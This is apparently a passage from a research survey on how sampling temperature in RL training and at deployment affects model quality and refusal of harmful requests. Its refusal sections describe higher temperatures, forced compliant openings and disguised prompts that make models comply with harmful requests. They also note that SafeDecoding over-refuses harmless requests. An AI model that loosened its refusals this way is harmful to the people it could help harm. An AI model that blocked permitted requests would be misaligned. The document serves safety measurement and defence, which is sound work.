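| Xu and colleagues | PPO, Pythia-1B, TL;DR | GPT-4o-mini, rival's summary | PPO loses ground from T = 1 to 0.25 | Lead over rivals |
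| Choi and colleagues | GOPO, Qwen3-8B, TL;DR | GPT-5, GRPO's summary | 58%, 57%, 57% at T = 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | Lead over a rival |
| Choi and colleagues | GOPO, Qwen3-8B, UltraChat | GPT-5, GRPO's answer | 55%, 53%, 53% at the same temperatures | Lead over a rival |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Reference policy at T = 0.25, TL;DR | People, greedy PPO's summary | 43% for the reference policy | Gain, at unequal temperatures |

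In most results, preference-trained models do worse near T = 1 than at some lower temperature. Greedy decoding was best for PPO on short summaries, while the chat models did best at 0.5 or 0.7.

These results provide very little evidence about the gain from reinforcement learning alone. The closest is Rafailov and colleagues' finding that PPO on TL;DR fell to the level of base GPT-J at high temperatures. They sampled all their methods over the same range of temperatures, so at the top of that range, fine-tuning and PPO together apparently did little to improve the summaries as judged by GPT-4. But base GPT-J is the model before both steps, so isolating the effect of PPO requires a comparison with the model that was only fine-tuned.

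All the methods Abas and colleagues compared started from the same fine-tuned model, which makes that model a suitable baseline. In a separate human evaluation on HH, it had a win rate of 58.2%, compared with 64.7% for DPO and 67.9% for PPO. Their temperature sweep leaves it out, however, so we can't tell whether the gain over it grows or shrinks as temperature rises. If the baseline won 58% at T = 0.5 and nine points less at T = 0.9, PPO's gain would rise from 10.5 points to 15, even though PPO's own win rate fell. If the baseline stayed at 58%, PPO's gain would shrink to 6 points.

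In the mathematics experiment by Lin and colleagues, greedy decoding helped the untrained model but not the trained one, so the gain from training was smaller at T = 0. If preference training behaves the same way, the untrained model would also have achieved part of a good win rate at low temperature. In Xiong and colleagues' main comparison, the fine-tuned starting point scored 0.27 on UltraRM-13B, against 2.15 for DPO. That gap is large, but a single figure doesn't show how the gain changes with temperature.

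A lead over a rival method is even less informative about the gain from training. GOPO could keep winning 55% of comparisons with GRPO at a temperature where both had lost their entire gain. None of these averages shows decisions on single prompts either.

### Judge noise and answer length

The noise in these measurements is often as large as the temperature effects. In the comparison of GOPO with GRPO on UltraChat at T = 0.9, the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate was 47% at step 150 and 59% at step 175. The policies can hardly have changed that much in 25 steps. Averaged over checkpoints, win rates at the three temperatures differed by about 2 points on the same task, so it would take many more comparisons to tell whether temperature affected the lead.

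Judges agree more often when the difference in quality is large. In the study by Rafailov and colleagues, two people agreed 87% of the time when comparing PPO at T = 1 with greedy PPO, but 65% of the time when comparing DPO with greedy PPO. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The evidence that sampling at T = 1 made that PPO model's summaries worse is therefore much stronger than the evidence on whether DPO or greedy PPO is better.

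GPT-4 can also get the size of the gain wrong even when it ranks the models correctly. With the concise prompt, it chose greedy PPO over the reference policy in 68% of comparisons, but people chose it in only 57%. The human figure is based on 122 responses and has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so it is compatible with no gain.

Temperature can also affect the score by changing the answer's length. A model stops writing when it picks a special end token. Suppose this token has a 0.5% chance at every step of a 200-token answer and is never the most likely choice before the end. Sampling at T = 1 then cuts the answer short 63% of the time, while greedy decoding always finishes it. A judge biased toward long answers will then favor greedy decoding, even if the extra text adds little.

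Several of the judges have preferences about length. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 with the simple prompt preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so they added the request for conciseness. Xu and colleagues explicitly asked for brevity. In a larger experiment by Xiong and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model won 30.5% of comparisons with GPT-4, but only 24.2% after a correction for length. Xiong and colleagues also report average lengths for each method, from 240 to 275 for the final versions, but these averages don't separate the effect of temperature on quality from its effect on length. Given the same answers, two judges with opposite preferences about length could disagree about whether lowering the temperature had helped.

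## How the temperature used in training affects the best temperature in use

Xu and colleagues suggested that their PPO model did worse at low temperatures because it had trained on answers sampled at T = 1. If so, a model should work best near its training temperature, and a customer who lowers the temperature would lose some of the gains from training. The experiments below vary the training temperature, the temperature in use, or both, and all use tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics and puzzle games.

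### What the rollout temperature changes

The rollout temperature affects which answers are scored during training. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time at T = 1, and its first token determines which of two possible answers it gives, one a refusal and the other harmful. If GRPO then trains on groups of eight rollouts, a group provides no learning signal when all eight earn the same reward.

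| Rollout temperature | Harmful answers | Groups of eight containing both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.08% |
| 1 | 1% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 31% |

At T = 0.5 the model almost never samples the harmful answer, so training can hardly make it any rarer. PPO can still update on a uniform group because it has a separate network that predicts rewards, but it can't penalise a harmful answer that the model never samples.

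Too high a training temperature also hurts, because the rollouts fill up with unlikely tokens and good answers become rare. Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and got satisfactory results only below about T = 1.4.

Training also lowers the model's entropy, so later rollouts are more alike and offer fewer differences to compare. When Oh and colleagues trained with PPO on the puzzle games Sokoban and FrozenLake at a fixed temperature of 1, entropy fell steadily towards zero. A higher rollout temperature counteracts this for a while by making the samples more varied.

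### Which policy the update trains

After sampling, the training code recalculates the probability of each rollout to update the weights. It can do this at the rollout temperature or at T = 1. If it uses the rollout temperature, the policy being trained is the one that produced the rollouts, and training raises the average reward at that temperature.

This doesn't make the rollout temperature the best one to use afterwards. Suppose a prompt has one good and one bad answer, each a single token, and training continues until the good one has a probability of 90% at the rollout temperature:

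| Rollout temperature | Good answers at T = 0 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100% | 90% | 82% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 83% |
| 1.4 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

Training has to open a larger gap between the two token scores to reach 90% at a higher temperature. The model trained at T = 1.4 therefore does best at every temperature above zero, and all three models do best under greedy decoding. The risk comes from raising the temperature after training, for example when a customer trains at 0.7 and serves at 1.0. The example assumes that training succeeds equally well at all three temperatures, which may not be true in practice.

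If the code samples at one temperature and updates the policy at T = 1, it makes an error that grows along the answer. Write π_r for the next-token probabilities at the rollout temperature and π_1 for those at T = 1. Let Q(v) be the average advantage of rollouts that continue with token v, where the advantage is the reward compared with the rest of the group, and let V be the average of Q under π_r. Leaving out clipping and other refinements, the average push on the score of token v is

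$$\pi_r(v)\,\big(Q(v) - V\big) + V\,\big(\pi_r(v) - \pi_1(v)\big)$$

The first term is the matched update times a constant, and the second is the error. The error is zero at the first token, where V averages to zero, but nonzero after an opening that usually leads to a good or bad result. After a good opening, hot rollouts push the later token probabilities closer together and cold rollouts push them further apart, whether or not the more likely tokens are better.

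Weighting each rollout by the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the sampler can correct the error. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) cap this ratio in *Let It Calm* because very large values make the updates erratic. The ratio already in PPO and GRPO doesn't help, because it compares the new policy with the old one, not with the sampler.

Zhuang and colleagues compared the two kinds of update. They sampled uncertain tokens at a higher temperature than the rest, then used either the same temperatures or a single base temperature in the update. Using the same temperatures made training more stable, especially early on, and gave better and longer answers. This evidence for matching the update to the sampler comes from one small model, and it does not show which temperature a customer should choose later.

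### Training at different fixed temperatures

In *T1*, Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics at several rollout temperatures, all with a top-p of 0.95. They normally used 64 rollouts per prompt, far more than the usual eight or so. The first row of the table shows their model before reinforcement learning.

| Rollout temperature | MATH500 | AIME | Omni-MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
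| Before training | 77.2% | 10.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.9 | 78.2% | 19.1% | 32.0% |
| 1.1 | 84.6% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| 1.2 | 86.4% | 29.3% | 38.6% |
| 1.3 | 84.6% | 24.3% | 36.4% |

Training at a temperature of 0.9 raised the MATH500 score by one point, while training at 1.2 raised it by nine. Hou and colleagues report that training at 1.0 or below often collapsed after a few steps. They suspect that once a policy starts to repeat itself or write nonsense, low-temperature sampling rarely produces a coherent answer that would let it recover. Their test of min-p, a filter that drops tokens far less likely than the top one, fits this explanation. At a temperature of 1.2, min-p made repetition worse and lowered the MATH500 score to 78.8%. The filter may also have dropped the tokens that would have ended a loop.

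Many of the models in earlier sections trained successfully at or below T = 1, so the collapse is not a general property of training at those temperatures. Hou and colleagues trained for long chains of reasoning, added an entropy bonus and updated the reference policy during training, and any of these could have changed which temperatures were stable. Their table compares only training temperatures, so it doesn't show whether the model trained at 1.2 works best when sampled at 1.2.

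Oh and colleagues come closer to testing that. They repeated their PPO runs on the two puzzle games at four other rollout temperatures, always without a KL penalty. They then tested every trained model, and the model before this training, at T = 0.5 on 64 new tasks with 128 attempts per task. The figures are averages over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals for single attempts.

| Rollout temperature | Sokoban, single attempt | Sokoban, solved all 128 times | FrozenLake, single attempt | FrozenLake, solved all 128 times |
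|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.7% | 0% | 26.3% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 45.6% ± 7.0 | 26.2% | 58.7% ± 15.0 | 41.2% |
| 0.7 | 40.2% ± 26.8 | 30.9% | 63.7% ± 7.1 | 54.7% |
| 1.0 | 46.5% ± 14.7 | 36.2% | 63.7% ± 5.9 | 50.9% |
| 1.3 | 53.6% ± 7.6 | 47.2% | 60.9% ± 12.1 | 47.5% |
| 1.5 | 57.4% ± 11.6 | 52.2% | 62.8% ± 6.8 | 54.7% |

If matching mattered much, training at 0.5, the temperature used in evaluation, should have given the best results, but it had the lowest average on FrozenLake and scored almost 12 points below training at 1.5 on Sokoban. The intervals are too wide for either ranking to be secure. The untrained model was also run at 0.5, so the gains compare models at the same temperature, and they were large in every row. On Sokoban, the gain was 25 points with matched temperatures and 37 points with the largest mismatch.

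The share of Sokoban tasks that the model solved in all 128 attempts rose with every increase in rollout temperature and doubled overall. This fits the prediction from the two-answer example that training at a high temperature forces larger gaps between token scores, which makes the model more consistent at a low temperature. FrozenLake showed no such trend.

Oh and colleagues also kept the rollout temperature at 1 and cut off unlikely tokens with top-p, top-k or min-p. On single attempts, none of the six settings clearly beat ordinary sampling.

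### Mixed, scheduled and learned temperatures

Since high and low temperatures each have drawbacks, several groups have tried changing the temperature within a training run. Oh and colleagues set it separately for each prompt, using a running estimate of how often the model succeeds. With their main PPO setting, a prompt the model always fails gets a temperature of 1.5, one at the target success rate gets 1, and one it always solves gets 0.67. The target rises from 25% to 50% during training. Compared with PPO at a fixed T = 1, single-attempt success rose from 46.5% to 61.1% on Sokoban and from 63.7% to 65.0% on FrozenLake, and entropy stayed several times higher. On Sokoban, a fixed temperature of 1.5 had already reached 57.4%, so higher temperatures alone may explain much of that improvement.

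During training, Zhuang and colleagues used a higher temperature for the tokens the model was most uncertain about. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 16.2% before training, 23.1% after training at a fixed temperature of 1.0, 24.6% at a fixed 1.2, and 26.7% with the token-level temperatures. They measured average accuracy on two of those benchmarks with answers sampled at T = 0.2, so training at 1.0 or above produced gains that appeared at a much lower temperature.

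They also gave the rollouts for each prompt different temperatures. A mixture from 1.0 to 1.4 did as well as the best single temperature, and better at step 95. Even a mixture of one temperature at 1.0 and four between 1.8 and 2.1 gave the same result as training at 1.0 alone. With the four between 2.8 and 3.1, accuracy was 51% instead of 56%. A few rollouts at a sensible temperature were apparently enough to keep training effective.

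Raising the temperature during training gave less consistent results. Increases of 0.1 every 50 steps worked about as well as a steady rise, but increases of 0.05 every 25 steps lowered accuracy, although the two stepped schedules raise the temperature at the same average rate. Zhuang and colleagues think the model needs time to settle after each increase, but chance differences between runs could also explain the result.

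In another experiment, Zhuang and colleagues applied token-level temperatures to a different 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its test performance dropped sharply after step 100, while its training reward stayed level with that of the T = 1 run. A developer who watched only the training reward would have missed the drop. The test used different problems from training as well as different decoding, so the experiment doesn't show whether temperature caused the drop.

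Yang and colleagues lower the temperature within each answer, on the grounds that the early tokens set its direction and the later ones fill in detail. The temperature for token t is

$$\tau_t = \max\{\,1 + \tau_{\max} - e^{t/d},\ \tau_{\min}\}$$

with τ_max = 1.2, and with τ_min = 0.1 for their smaller models. At the start of training d is 25, so the temperature reaches 0.1 by about the 19th token. They increase d by 5 at every step, because too many tokens at a very low temperature lead to repetition, and after 100 steps the fall takes about 390 tokens. (The opening template tokens stay at T = 1.)

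This schedule beat fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2 on the chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16. The improvement in the worst of 16 answers lasted only when Yang and colleagues corrected for the difference between the sampler and the trained policy. The schedule also improved majority votes from models they had not trained, so part of its benefit comes from better samples rather than from what the model learns.

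In *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026) learn the temperature during training. For each rollout, they calculate how likely it would have been at each of several candidate temperatures. They then give more weight to candidates that make above-average rollouts likely and less to those that make below-average ones likely. The method needs no extra sampling and outperformed fixed and hand-scheduled temperatures on five mathematics benchmarks.

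### Sharpened and reward-trained models at other temperatures

In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only to reduce the entropy of its own token choices, using ten steps on a single problem with no answer key. Its MATH500 score rose from 53.0% to 78.8%. When they raised the temperature in use, the average score on four mathematics benchmarks fell steadily for models trained this way but often rose for reward-trained models.

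The decline occurs because reducing entropy is much like lowering the temperature, so raising the temperature afterwards undoes it. For the reward-trained models, Gao and colleagues suggest that rewards lift good tokens from the bottom of the ranking only as far as the middle, where sampling needs a higher temperature to reach them. But many good tokens must reach the top, because greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token, and Lin and colleagues found that reward training improved greedy answers by 22 points.

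Sharpening a model after reinforcement learning can also reduce its score. Gao and colleagues' method lowered one such model's average from 44.1% to 39.1%. Lowering the temperature might have a similar effect, but the comparison is loose because training, unlike temperature, can change how tokens rank by probability. The method's average scores could also vary by a factor of two between runs that differed only in random seed, so Gao and colleagues repeated each experiment at least 16 times.

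### Repetition under greedy decoding

In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) report greedy and sampled scores for the same models before and after training. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models with GRPO at a rollout temperature of 0.7. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for the versions trained on all 1,389 problems in the LIMR dataset. The sampled answers used a top-p of 0.95.

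| Model | Sampled, T = 0.6 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, before training | 19.9% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, after training | 40.1% | 41.8% |
| Gain | 20.2 points | 19.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, before training | 53.6% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, after training | 56.6% | 46.1% |
| Gain | 3.0 points | 7.4 points |

Qwen2.5-Math's score after training and its gain from training both survive greedy decoding. Jiang and colleagues also trained the model on smaller selections of problems, and every trained version scored within 1.7 points of its sampled result with greedy decoding.

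DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned by imitating the long answers of a larger reasoning model, scores much lower with greedy decoding. The trained versions lose between 10 and 18 points. The version in the table loses 10.5 points, but the untrained model loses even more, so the gain from training is larger under greedy decoding than under sampling. The trained model's drop alone therefore doesn't show that greedy decoding removed the effect of training.

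The larger gain under greedy decoding is uncertain. This model's greedy answers were limited to 12,288 tokens and its sampled answers to 32,768. Training also used the shorter limit, so it may have taught the model to finish within that limit, which would help the greedy score most. Greedy results also varied far more between training runs than sampled results did, and the greedy gain ranged from 0.6 to 7.4 points depending on the selection of problems.

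Jiang and colleagues attribute the low greedy scores to repetition. A model that has written the same passage several times assigns a very high probability to continuing it. Suppose that at T = 1, a model in such a loop has a 0.1% chance of leaving it at each token. The chance that it is still in the loop after 5,000 tokens is then under 1%. At T = 0.5, the chance of leaving at each token falls to about one in a million, so the model has a 99.5% chance of still being in the loop after 5,000 tokens, and with greedy decoding it never leaves. The question also has much less effect on the output once a loop begins. In Qwen2.5-Math's loops, removing the question from the prompt changed each token's log-probability by only about a hundredth as much as it did before the loop.

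Before reinforcement learning, 21.3% of Qwen2.5-Math's greedy answers and 22.5% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill's ended in such a loop on problems from the training sets. Despite these similar rates, only DeepSeek-R1-Distill did worse with greedy decoding, so the frequency of loops doesn't by itself predict how much accuracy a model loses. Perhaps Qwen2.5-Math loops mostly on problems that it would get wrong anyway.

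### Whether the two temperatures need to match

Polaris-4B-Preview is a version of Qwen3-4B with further reinforcement learning. According to Zhuang and colleagues, its developers proposed raising the temperature gradually during training. They suggest running the finished model at T = 1.4. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, ran it at that temperature on the AIME 2025 problems, and it clearly beat Qwen3-4B on a single attempt. This shows that a reward-trained model can do well at a high temperature. But they tested Polaris only at 1.4, so the result doesn't show whether it would do worse at a lower temperature, or whether matching the training temperature helped.

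In their wider tests, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy hardly changed across the temperatures they tried, up to 1.2. For a model like that, no temperature is much better than the others for single answers, so there is no best temperature for training to match.

The experiments support matching the update to the sampler, but they do not show that the temperature in use has to match the one in training. The most direct test, by Oh and colleagues, found no advantage for the matched setting. In other experiments, models trained at 0.7 kept their gains under greedy decoding, and models trained at 1.0 or above showed gains at 0.2. A full test would train copies of one model at several temperatures, then run each copy and the untrained model at all of them. Oh and colleagues varied the training temperature but ran the trained models only at 0.5. Their experiment therefore does not cover models used at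 a higher temperature than they were trained at, where the two-answer example predicts the most harm.

All these rewards were for correct answers or completed tasks, so applying the findings to refusal or honesty requires inference. A refusal of one or two sentences leaves little room for repetitive loops, so DeepSeek-R1-Distill's large drops in performance under greedy decoding are a poor guide to refusal rates. The supply of informative rollouts could matter more than it does in mathematics, because a model that already refuses most harmful requests seldom produces the answers that training needs to penalise. Sampling rollouts at a higher temperature would produce more of these answers. If a learned reward model scores the rollouts, it would also have to judge stranger text, and its scoring errors could then affect what the policy learns.

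## Refusal of harmful requests across temperatures

Several groups have tested refusal by sending harmful requests to released models at different temperatures. Developers usually train such models with supervised fine-tuning and preference methods, only some of which are reinforcement learning. None of the studies below also tested a version of the model from before reinforcement learning at each temperature. They therefore measure how often models refuse and whether they refuse each prompt, but not how much reinforcement learning improved refusal.

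### Temperatures from 0 to 1

An early comparison found little effect. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, tested 56 models, most of them at T = 0.7, on 440 unsafe requests covering 44 topics. They then ran six open-weight models again with greedy decoding:

| Requests fulfilled | T = 0.7 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 22% | 23% |
| Llama-3-70B | 35% | 36% |
| Gemma-7B | 18% | 21% |
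| Vicuna-7B | 32% | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 65% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 68% | 65% |

Xie and colleagues concluded that the choice had no significant impact. The average moved only from 40% to 41%, and even the largest change, for Vicuna, was 22 requests. But these averages don't show whether a model fulfilled the same requests both times.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tracked how four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) responded to individual harmful requests. The 876 requests came from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and had no added text designed to defeat a refusal. Each model answered each request five times at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer (limited help with warnings) or compliance.

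Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of answers to a request that carry the most common label:

$$\mathrm{SSI} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Here n_c is the number of answers with label c, and N is the total number of answers. Five refusals score 1, and four refusals and one partial answer score 0.8. The first two rows of the table are averages over the four models. The last two are for Llama 3.1 8B alone and use a different judge.

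| | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability index | 0.977 | 0.959 | 0.950 | 0.942 |
| Requests with mixed labels | 7.8% | 13.9% | 16.8% | 19.4% |
| One answer matches the majority of five | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Majority of three matches the majority of five | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

Stability falls with every increase in temperature, but it varies about as much between models. At T = 1, Gemma's answers had mixed labels on 12.6% of requests and Llama's on 23.6%. Stability varies even more by topic. Across all 20 answers, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text had a stability score below 0.8, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that models are least consistent when it is unclear whether a request is harmful.

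Temperature does not explain all of the mixed labels. Even with greedy decoding, small numerical differences on the GPU can change a token, and with it the rest of the answer. Llama gave five identical greedy answers to 73% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 to 18%. The judge was also inconsistent, giving mixed labels to 9 of the 154 sets of identical answers from Qwen 2.5. The 7.8% at T = 0 is therefore a rough noise floor, and the 12-point rise above it is a better estimate of the effect of temperature than the full 19.4%.

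Over all 20 answers, an average of 24.9% of requests had mixed labels. Counting partial answers as refusals lowers that to 11.4%, the share of requests on which a model fully complied in some answers but not in others. The second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with Claude on 89.1% of labels for the two models whose answers both judged. When Larsen kept only the answers on which the judges agreed, the share of requests with mixed labels for those two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%.

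### Less stable but also less compliant

The models complied with harmful requests least often at T = 1, in 3.0% of answers, although their decisions were least stable at that temperature. That rate is about half the average across all four temperatures, which is about 6% based on Larsen's label counts.

The two results are compatible because the index measures consistency, not safety. A model that always complies scores 1. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 requests at T = 0 and complies with the other ten. At T = 1, it complies 60% of the time with those ten and 3% of the time with the 90. With many samples, stability drops from 1 to 0.933, while compliance drops from 10% to 8.7%. Average compliance falls even though the model has become less safe on the 90 requests, because the improvement on the other ten is larger in total.

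Comparing the four models leads to the same conclusion. Gemma was the most stable but refused the fewest harmful requests (78.5%), while Qwen 3 refused the most (92.5%) and tied for the lowest stability.

Larsen's other explanation for the drop in compliance is that answers at T = 1 may be too incoherent to help anyone. This is plausible because the experiment did not use top-p or top-k to cut off unlikely tokens. Larsen did not measure coherence, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

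Larsen also uses the stability results to recommend how many answers a safety test should collect per request: one with greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when mixing temperatures. These numbers are probably too low. The chance that one answer matches the majority of five is the same as the stability index. Because that answer is among the five, a request that a model refuses 60% of the time would score about 70%. Using all five answers gives 100% agreement by construction, so the experiment can't show that five are enough. Matching the majority is also a lenient goal, since it ignores a harmful answer that turns up one time in five.

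### Temperatures above 1

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested higher temperatures on seven Qwen, Gemma and Llama models of up to 27 billion parameters. They used 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful requests and the rest requests that a model should answer. They recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten answers per prompt at T = 1, 1.5 and 2 and counted how often the model still refused. Three judge models voted on each answer, and their verdict matched the majority of three human annotators on 45 of 50 answers.

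| Prompts refused under greedy decoding | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers that still refuse, average | 96.8% | 95.1% | 91.9% |
| Prompts with a non-refusal among ten answers, range over models | 3.2–17.2% | 5.9–25.8% | 14.5–38.2% |

A single answer sampled at T = 2 usually matches the greedy decision, but for up to 38% of these prompts, at least one of ten answers does not refuse. Gemma-4-12B kept the most refusals. Qwen3.8-27B, the largest model, kept only 84% of its refusals on prompts from WildJailbreak, one of the three collections.

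The overall refusal rate fell by less than these figures suggest, from about 88% of harmful requests under greedy decoding to 85% at T = 2, averaged over models and collections. At high temperature, the models answered some requests they had refused under greedy decoding, but they also refused some they had answered. Two versions of Gemma refused at least as many of the harmful requests in the JailbreakBench collection at T = 2 as under greedy decoding. Comparing only the averages misses most of the changed decisions, and the same could be true of the SORRY-Bench comparison.

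Temperature changes the wording of refusals more than their number. Howard and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-7B's answers to harmful requests that it had refused greedily:

| Qwen2.5-7B's answers | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a stock opening | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 32.2% | 45.2% |
| Coherent answer that does not refuse | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
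| Garbled or unclear | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Counting refusals by matching stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" would show a 25-point drop between T = 1 and T = 2, when the actual drop was about 3 points. Results on refusal and temperature that rely on phrase matching therefore warrant caution.

Every model in this experiment also used some method of cutting off unlikely tokens, which made a temperature of 2 less extreme than it sounds. With its usual top-p of 0.9, Llama-3.1-8B produced garbled text in 70.5% of answers at T = 1.5 and in nearly all answers at T = 2, so Howard and colleagues switched it to a stricter method that adapts the cut-off at each token. Without such a cut-off, raising the temperature would mostly produce nonsense, which is not a proper refusal and is no use to an attacker.

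Earlier research has also found that attackers can weaken the refusals of open-weight models by changing decoding settings.

### Why reasoning models seem more sensitive

Two studies of reasoning models report a clearer decline in safety as temperature rises. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill with 7 and 8 billion parameters at temperatures up to 1.2. Both were less safe at higher temperatures. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of requests on which all five sampled answers were safe fell from 30% to less than 20%.

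Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, varied the temperature of the same two models after giving them extra safety training called PreSafe. Harmful compliance rose with temperature, and on WildJailbreak it rose sharply above T = 0.8. Changing top-p or top-k had a smaller effect.

These results are consistent with the small differences in *SORRY-Bench*, which compared only T = 0.7 and T = 0. The largest effects should appear at higher temperatures. Suppose the first token determines whether the model complies, and at T = 1 a refusal opening has a probability of 99% and a compliant one 1%. Compliance is then 0.1% at T = 0.7, 2% at T = 1.2 and 9% at T = 2. If ten compliant openings share the 1% equally, compliance at T = 2 is 24%.

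The effect of temperature also depends on whether the harmful request is disguised. Jiang and Chen and their colleagues used WildJailbreak prompts that disguise the request. Larsen used direct requests, and Howard and colleagues used only the undisguised prompts from WildJailbreak. If a response can open in only two ways, refusing or complying, a refusal probability of 99.99% at T = 1 drops only to 99% at T = 2, while one of 95% drops to 81%. A disguise that makes refusal slightly less certain at T = 1 can therefore make it much less certain at a higher temperature.

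Reasoning models may be more sensitive to temperature because they write hundreds of tokens before answering, any of which could lead them towards a harmful answer. Jiang and colleagues judged the reasoning and the final answer separately on StrongReject, a set of policy-violating requests. The answer was unsafe 61% of the time after unsafe reasoning and 4% of the time after safe reasoning. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model complied with 70.9% of StrongReject requests when it reasoned first and 3.1% with reasoning turned off. Neither comparison varied the temperature, so the link between long reasoning and sensitivity to temperature is an inference.

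Jiang and colleagues' measure also makes the decline look larger because it requires all five answers to a request to be safe, which penalises inconsistency as well as unsafe answers. At T = 0.6, 35.3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers to a subset of 60 StrongReject requests were safe, but all five answers were safe for only 15.0% of the requests. With greedy decoding, 36.4% of its answers to the full set of 310 requests were safe. The comparison is rough because the sets differ, but the average apparently changed little. On WildJailbreak, nine of the 12 reasoning models they tested had a higher average safety rate at their default sampling settings than with greedy decoding, though the prompt sets again differed in size.

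### Whether the first few tokens settle a refusal

These patterns may arise because the opening of an answer largely decides whether it is a refusal. Howard and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mainly shapes a model's first few output tokens. If so, temperature affects refusals mostly by changing those tokens, and once a model has written "I'm sorry, but I", even a high temperature will rarely turn the rest into a harmful answer.

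Refusals open in very similar ways. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, and 87 of those refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". At T = 2, 57% of the samples for those 91 requests began with the same four tokens as the greedy response, 19% opened with another recognised refusal, and 24% did not open with a recognised refusal.

Howard and colleagues also looked for features, or patterns of activity inside the model, that tend to accompany refusal. One such feature was active at 56% of the first four positions when a sample repeated the greedy opening, but at only 26% when it refused in different words. Control features changed little with temperature. This correlation doesn't show that weaker activity makes a model comply.

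Forcing a different opening gives more direct evidence. When Xie and colleagues made answers begin with a short compliant phrase, Llama-3-8B fulfilled 76% of unsafe requests, up from 22%. Gemma-7B fulfilled only 37%, up from 18%, so some models can still refuse after a compliant opening.

The opposite intervention also works. SafeDecoding, an existing defence, uses a second model tuned for safety to choose the first two tokens and then lets the original model continue. Howard and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, with ordinary sampling at T = 2 for the remaining tokens. Of the requests the model refused under greedy decoding, it still refused between 98% and 99.7%, depending on the collection, up from about 92% without SafeDecoding. However, it also refused many requests unnecessarily, answering only 34% of the harmless JailbreakBench requests, compared with 88% under ordinary sampling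 at the same temperature.

The decision to refuse seems to form before the first token. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity at the end of the prompt. Given one prompt that the model would refuse under greedy decoding and one that it would answer, the classifier ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. So the first tokens may matter mainly because random sampling can overturn an earlier decision there.

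This account fits reasoning models less well, because their first tokens usually begin the reasoning instead of the answer. PreSafe trains the model to refuse harmful requests before it starts to reason. Compliance still rises with temperature, perhaps because a high temperature can make the model miss this early refusal and go on to reason about the request, which is when it was least safe before the extra training. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

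### Checking the greedy answer before sampling

If a refusal shows in the first few tokens, software can check for one cheaply before it samples. Refusal-gated decoding, the method that Howard and colleagues propose, works as follows:

1. The model reads the prompt, and the software stores the result so that it can start again from the same point.
2. The model begins a greedy answer. After each token, the software checks whether the text could still be the start of a known refusal. "I" could become "I cannot help", so it passes, while "Here" does not.
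3. As soon as the text stops matching, the software discards it and samples a new answer from the prompt at the high temperature.
4. If the text keeps matching, the model finishes the greedy answer and the user receives that refusal.

The list of known refusals combines common phrases with openings that the researchers collected from each model. They kept a new opening only if at least 98% of the answers that began with it were refusals.

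At T = 2, this raised the average share of greedy-decoding refusals that were preserved from 91.9% to 98.3%. Among prompts refused under greedy decoding, the share that got at least one non-refusal in ten answers fell from between 14.5% and 38.2% to between 1.5% and 11.9%. The check usually ended within about three tokens, so it delayed the typical non-refused answer by only 2% to 4%. At least 98% of the prompts that a model answered under greedy decoding still went to ordinary high-temperature sampling.

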